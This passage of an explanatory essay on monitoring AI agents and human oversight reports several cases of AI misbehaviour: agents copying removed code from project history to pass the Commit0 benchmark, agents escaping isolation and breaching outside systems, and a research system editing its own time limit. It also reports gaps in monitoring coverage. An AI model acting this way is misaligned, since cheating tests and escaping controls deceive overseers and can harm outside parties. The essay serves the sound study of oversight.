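2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A program uses these numbers to place every action on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
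4. The tool colours the parts of the map where one group's actions are unusually dense.
5. A person clicks on points in the coloured areas, reads the original actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

The colouring in step 4 depends on a simple subtraction. At each point on the map,

difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

If 5 per cent of one agent's actions fall in a small area where the other agents average 0.5 per cent, the area will stand out, but an area that holds 20 per cent of every agent's actions will not. The tool does not show whether a difference is bad, and many differences are harmless habits.

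Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to find a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a programming benchmark in which agents rewrite code that the organisers removed. On the map, the model MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of actions that read the project's saved history. The history still contained the original code, and the model was copying it. After the organisers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent, and four other models lost about 12 percentage points each. The fall in scores is strong evidence, independent of a reviewer's opinion, that the flaw mattered.

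On two more benchmarks, the tool found cheating that others had already reported. In each of the three investigations, the researchers spent less than ten minutes on review and read no more than 12 actions.

To measure how much effort the tool saved, Zhong and colleagues had it rank the actions for review. They then counted how far down the list the first clear case of misbehaviour appeared, and compared this with reading the actions in random order.

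| Benchmark | Position of first case, Hodoscope's order | Position of first case, random order | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 | 6-fold |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 | 23-fold |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 | 10-fold |

These are estimates of reading effort, not times measured from real reviewers. A program labelled actions as misbehaviour if they matched fixed rules, but a person might read the first case of misbehaviour without recognising it.

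The misbehaviour was also common enough that someone reading actions at random would find it within about 100. If only one action in 100,000 were bad, even a 23-fold reduction in reading would leave thousands of actions to review. Misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster, and misbehaviour that every group shares will not stand out. Hodoscope is therefore better suited to finding repeated misbehaviour than a one-off disaster.

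### Recognising a known fault and naming a new one

Zhong and colleagues showed the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent searched a project's history for the answer to its task. Claude called this a routine step and recognised the problem only after reading a report that explained the cheating.

A monitor can recognise known misbehaviour by matching a record to a description or to earlier examples, but to name a new kind, someone has to see that a pattern nobody has listed defeats the purpose of the task. In Commit0, seeing this required knowing that the agents were supposed to write the code themselves.

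Once a person has named a new kind of behaviour, a monitor can start looking for it. Zhong and colleagues tested this by picking six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's map and adding them to the instructions of four AI judges. The judges had already been told to look for cheating, so the test measured what the examples added.

| AI judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples |
|---|---|---|
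| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with high reasoning effort | 0.967 | 0.926 |

The examples helped the two weakest judges and made the strongest one worse. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the strongest judge's hit rate fell from 86 to 58 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have led it to focus on particular tricks and rely less on its own broader reasoning. A developer who adds every newly discovered trick to a monitor's instructions should therefore check that the monitor still detects everything else.

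The evidence does not show that naming new kinds of misbehaviour will remain a job for people. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that it will, and they did not test whether an AI judge could find the flaw in Commit0 if it had the same map. OpenAI's judges found failures in ChatGPT conversations without a list of what to look for. The person using Hodoscope also had a good deal of help from the tool, which reduced thousands of actions to a few coloured patches.

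Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* reports that people reading long agent records scored below the best AI monitors. People help most on cases that a monitor has already flagged. But people who work with an agent every day can learn things that are not obvious from its records, as the researchers using Astra did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions.

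### What developers have not measured

The most important unknown is how much misbehaviour gets past every stage of monitoring. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company's monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* reports that an agent's written reasoning has also become a weaker basis for monitoring since September 2026.

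People could estimate the number of misses by reading a random sample of the records that the monitors cleared. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 contained misbehaviour, they would have to read about 30,000 records and find no misbehaviour. At ten minutes each, this would take 5,000 hours. The estimate would be right only if the readers recognised misbehaviour when they saw it.

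Testing with planted cases takes less work. OpenAI uses AI agents to try to provoke misbehaviour in its models, and it can also use the resulting cases to test whether its safeguards detect misbehaviour. As with the images of guns that airports add to X-rays of bags, these cases can measure the hit rate only for the kinds of misbehaviour that the testers produce.

Monitors also cannot detect misbehaviour in records they never receive. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026. METR estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring. If coverage were 85 per cent and the monitor caught 90 per cent of the misbehaviour in the records it received, it would catch about 77 per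 cent overall.

The accuracy of the people who review the alerts is also unknown. Escalated cases should contain enough misbehaviour to keep reviewers attentive, but a reviewer who starts from an AI investigator's reconstruction may accept its mistakes, much as doctors accepted wrong advice. Counting alerts does not measure how often reviewers dismiss a real incident.

Even a correct flag may arrive too late. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that one of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September took place on 15 May and was discovered ten days later. Another took place on 18 July, and OpenAI did not discover it until 9 August.

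OpenAI now aims to be much faster. High-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes when paging is switched on, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through its new system, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI had strengthened the system after that incident, and a replay cannot show how quickly people would have acted on the alert.

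In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a system in November that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system shortens this last step, but not the time people take to investigate and decide. One incident is not enough to establish how long people usually take, or how often an agent has already done the damage by then.

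## Reasons to keep a person that do not depend on better detection

At OpenAI, AI models read the records first and people decide what to do about the worst alerts. That arrangement can make sense even if the people are worse than the models at reading records, because "keep a human in the loop" can mean three different things:

1. A person detects signals that the machine misses.
2. A person should have the authority to decide what happens.
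3. Someone must answer for the result.

Experiments can test the first claim, and the evidence for it gets weaker as machines improve. The other two are about power and responsibility, and they could be true even if the machine detected everything better. Most people want a judge to pass sentence, for example, even if a formula predicts reoffending more accurately.

One argument for keeping a person in authority is that detecting something doesn't determine what to do about it. Choosing a detection threshold means deciding how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss. That is a judgement about harm, and the people affected may want it made by someone they can question. This is a reason for a person to choose the threshold, but not for a person to approve each item. Letting people overrule a better detector case by case usually loses some accuracy.

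One argument for keeping a person is that a program cannot pay compensation, lose a licence or go to prison, so a person or an organisation has to answer for what it does. This doesn't show that the person who answers should be the one at the screen. A company can answer for its product without approving every use of it, and it may have had far more control over the product than the person using it.

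### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
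- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition in a public place. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" must confirm it separately. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

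Article 14 sets no standard for how many errors an overseer has to catch, beyond the word "effectively". Its clause on automation bias requires only that people can stay aware of the problem. Awareness is weak protection, since physicians with 20 hours of training in language models still did worse when the advice contained errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between the providers of AI systems and the organisations that deploy them.

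Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, set these dates in July 2026. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary coding agent is in neither category, so most of the permission prompts that developers answer would fall outside Article 14 even after it takes effect.

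### When oversight shields the wrong people

Some critics think that requirements like these can do harm. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, some required that officials could depart from its advice, and some demanded that oversight be "meaningful". Green's argument against them has three steps:

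1. People cannot reliably provide the oversight that these policies call for.
2. The policies still make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt.
3. When an algorithm does harm, the blame falls on the official who used it rather than on the leaders who chose it or the company that sold it.

For the first step, Green cites London police officers who judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which increased the number of people in detention. As an exception, Green mentions child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

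A Wisconsin case illustrates the second step. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green finds this contradictory, because a program can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that is not allowed to change any.

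The third step uses a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the companies behind the software blamed how police had used it. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators did fail, because a tool with that error rate could still supply leads if detectives checked each one properly. But the department's leaders had chosen a system that depended almost entirely on that check.

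Green's first step is well supported, but the second is harder to establish. His examples show that officials used human oversight to defend an algorithm, but not that they would have rejected the algorithm without it. Comparing similar agencies with and without an oversight mandate would give better evidence.

Green does not want the algorithms to run without people. He proposes that an agency justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and then get public approval before using it. An agency could produce that evidence with a test like Anthropic's study, which planted dangerous commands among ordinary ones.

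Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names the problem in Green's third step. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for an accident they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up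 and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

Elish argues that control of an aircraft is now divided among pilots, software and designers, while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. US rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the flight.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the public learned that its software was at fault. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had months to find the cause before the press took an interest. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely publicised accidents. She chose her cases to explain the idea, so they don't show how common it is. The operators in them did make mistakes, and the question is how much of the blame they deserve. When 86 per cent of testers approve a dangerous command,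 punishing the next developer who approves one is unlikely to stop others from doing the same.

### What a person can still secure

Human oversight has other benefits that don't require people to be good at spotting errors. One is contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and get a new one. A person who appeals may bring a fact that the algorithm never had, for example that the criminal record in the file belongs to someone else with the same name. As in the example of the professor's broken leg, the reviewer then needs only the authority to act on the new fact, not special insight. A right to human review still has serious weaknesses in practice. Green objects that it helps people only after the harm, that many of them lack the means to use it, and that reviewers often overrule algorithms wrongly.

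A person can also stop a system, which matters most when the system is failing in a way that nobody planned for. But a system may interfere with the controls meant to limit it. When Sakana AI tested a system that automates scientific research, the system ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit. The stop control therefore has to be something the system can't change, and the person in charge of it has to know when to use it.

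People can also expose errors that every copy of a model shares. Suppose 1,000 clinics each see one case of an unusual disease. If each doctor has an independent 10 per cent chance of misreading it, about 100 patients get the wrong diagnosis. If all the clinics use one model, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the model misreads the disease, the expected number of errors is also 100, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all 1,000 patients get the wrong diagnosis.

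If doctors at these clinics also judged the cases themselves, about 900 of them would disagree with the faulty model, and somebody could notice the pattern. This would work even if the doctors were no more accurate than the model, but they would have to judge independently, and someone would have to collect the disagreements. If they see the model's answer first and defer to it, there will be fewer disagreements to notice. A second model from another developer might provide some of the same protection, as long as it doesn't share the first one's errors.

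### The right number by the wrong method

Checking an AI agent's result is not enough if someone must be able to defend how the agent got it. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex did ordinary scientific tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with figures inside the permitted range and passed, but the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". When the researchers examined how the agent had worked, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average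 speed.

An even less visible error could occur when an agent passed data between Python and MATLAB. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so every label can shift by one frame of video. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment. The lead researcher used simple plots to look for such problems. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their traces should rise and fall in turn. Plotting those traces can reveal mixed-up data, but a one-frame shift might not be visible.

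Passi and Singh conclude that intervening is only one of four parts of oversight, along with knowing what the agent can do, observing what it is doing, and controlling what it may do. They think developers focus on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. They cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

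They recommend that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also recommend that employers specify who can halt an agent, demand a rerun or dispute a result, and give those people the time and training to do so. Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory where people were looking for failures, so it shows how such failures happen but not how often. A program could also check for the proxy fly once somebody had thought of it. Still, the case is good evidence that a person who is accountable for a result needs access to more than the result.

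### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, makes a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". It extends Bainbridge's argument about fading skill and attention with a feedback loop:

1. Tired or inattentive people approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim.
2. Developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate the agent.
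3. The agent learns to produce more plans of that kind.
4. People examine them even less.

Figures from Claude Code show why approval would be a poor signal for training. Users approve about 97 per cent of ordinary requests, and Anthropic's testers approved about 86 per cent of dangerous commands. If those rates held for the same people, they would be only about 1.13 times as likely to approve a harmless command as a dangerous one, and a developer would learn almost nothing about safety from their approval.

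The paper presents the loop as a possibility and reports no case of it. It is a position paper, and much of the research it reviews concerns people who use AI to write or make decisions, not people who supervise agents for months. The evidence on lost skill is also mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. The claim that oversight makes overseers worse is therefore plausible but unproven.

Its proposals include regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and known errors planted in an agent's output to test whether the overseer notices them. Employers could also track whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that a manager could misuse the data. They also recommend asking people to record their own view before seeing the agent's, though that step did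 not help the physicians who classified heart sounds.

They answer the objection that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary by noting that nobody has demonstrated such systems, while the agents in use now already need supervision. They answer the objection that better tools will be enough by arguing that no interface can fix a work schedule that exhausts people.

### The officer who doubted the warning

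Supporters of human control often cite Stanislav Petrov. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

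Petrov later explained his reasons to journalists. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the warning system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, although it was too early for them to rule out an attack.

The satellite system counted launches but had no information about how a war was likely to start. Suppose only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while nearly every malfunction would show that few. Seeing only five would then multiply the odds of a false alarm by about 100. Petrov could explain what he knew about how a war would start, so designers could have programmed it into the system. But a system that dismissed every small launch would also miss a real attack that began with a few missiles.

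One success is weak evidence that such judgements are reliable, because an infallible officer is only twice as likely to get a single case right as someone tossing a coin. Petrov recalled thinking that the odds were about even. No real attack has followed a warning like this, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have a perfect record. American officers rightly dismissed false warnings in 1979 and 1980, but those cases are weak evidence for the same reason.

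The case is better evidence for giving people authority over the decision than for relying on them for detection. Nobody could have reversed a nuclear strike, so it made sense to have a step where someone could wait for more evidence. An automatic delay would have provided the same few minutes, but someone would still have had to decide how to use them.

### A minute to decide

Twenty years later, in March 2003, people also made the decision when a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet during the invasion of Iraq. The jet was returning to its base in Kuwait, and both of its crew died. In April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

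The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile aimed at radar sites. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. The jet's equipment for signalling that it was friendly was probably not working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment for a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

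The crew were in the loop and had the power to hold fire. But almost everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check, and waiting could have killed them if the classification had been right.

A US Defense Science Board report in 2005 pointed out that Patriot units had many chances to fire on friendly aircraft by mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions near some 60 units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If one observation in a million led to a mistaken shot, three million observations would be expected to produce three. Enemy aircraft and missiles were rare by comparison, so a good threshold for firing would have been very strict. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training. If another approval step had been added without those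 changes, the crew would still have had only a minute to decide and a misleading label to rely on.

### What makes authority real

These cases suggest that a person who is supposed to decide needs time, independent information, the power to stop the system, and protection from punishment for stopping it.

Petrov had several minutes to decide, and the Patriot crew had about one. Overseers can also run short of time when they have too many decisions to make. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

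To check a machine's verdict, a person needs information from another source. Petrov had the radars and his knowledge of the system's faults, and the biology researchers had plots of the flies' movements. A reviewer who sees only an agent's summary of its own work is closer to the position of the Patriot crew.

A person who can stop a system has to be able to do so without further approvals, at least when delay is dangerous. Stopping should also leave the system in a safe state. Switching off a training run is usually safe, but cutting the power to a machine mid-operation may not be.

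Protection from punishment is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on the screen. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm. People also face smaller consequences, such as a missed deadline or an annoyed manager, which can change what they detect.

Suppose an employer considers one miss as bad as 73 false alarms, so it wants the threshold from the earlier example that finds 40 of 50 signals. If a false alarm gets the reviewer into as much trouble as a miss, the reviewer's best threshold finds only about 9. The employer then loses about 31 signals because of how it treats mistakes, even though the reviewer's skill is the same.

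The pressure may be even stronger in practice, because everyone notices an unnecessary stop, while a miss may never be discovered. Mitchell and her co-authors recommend an overseer who does not benefit when the work is approved. Most people who answer a coding agent's permission prompts do benefit, since they are waiting for the agent to finish their own task.
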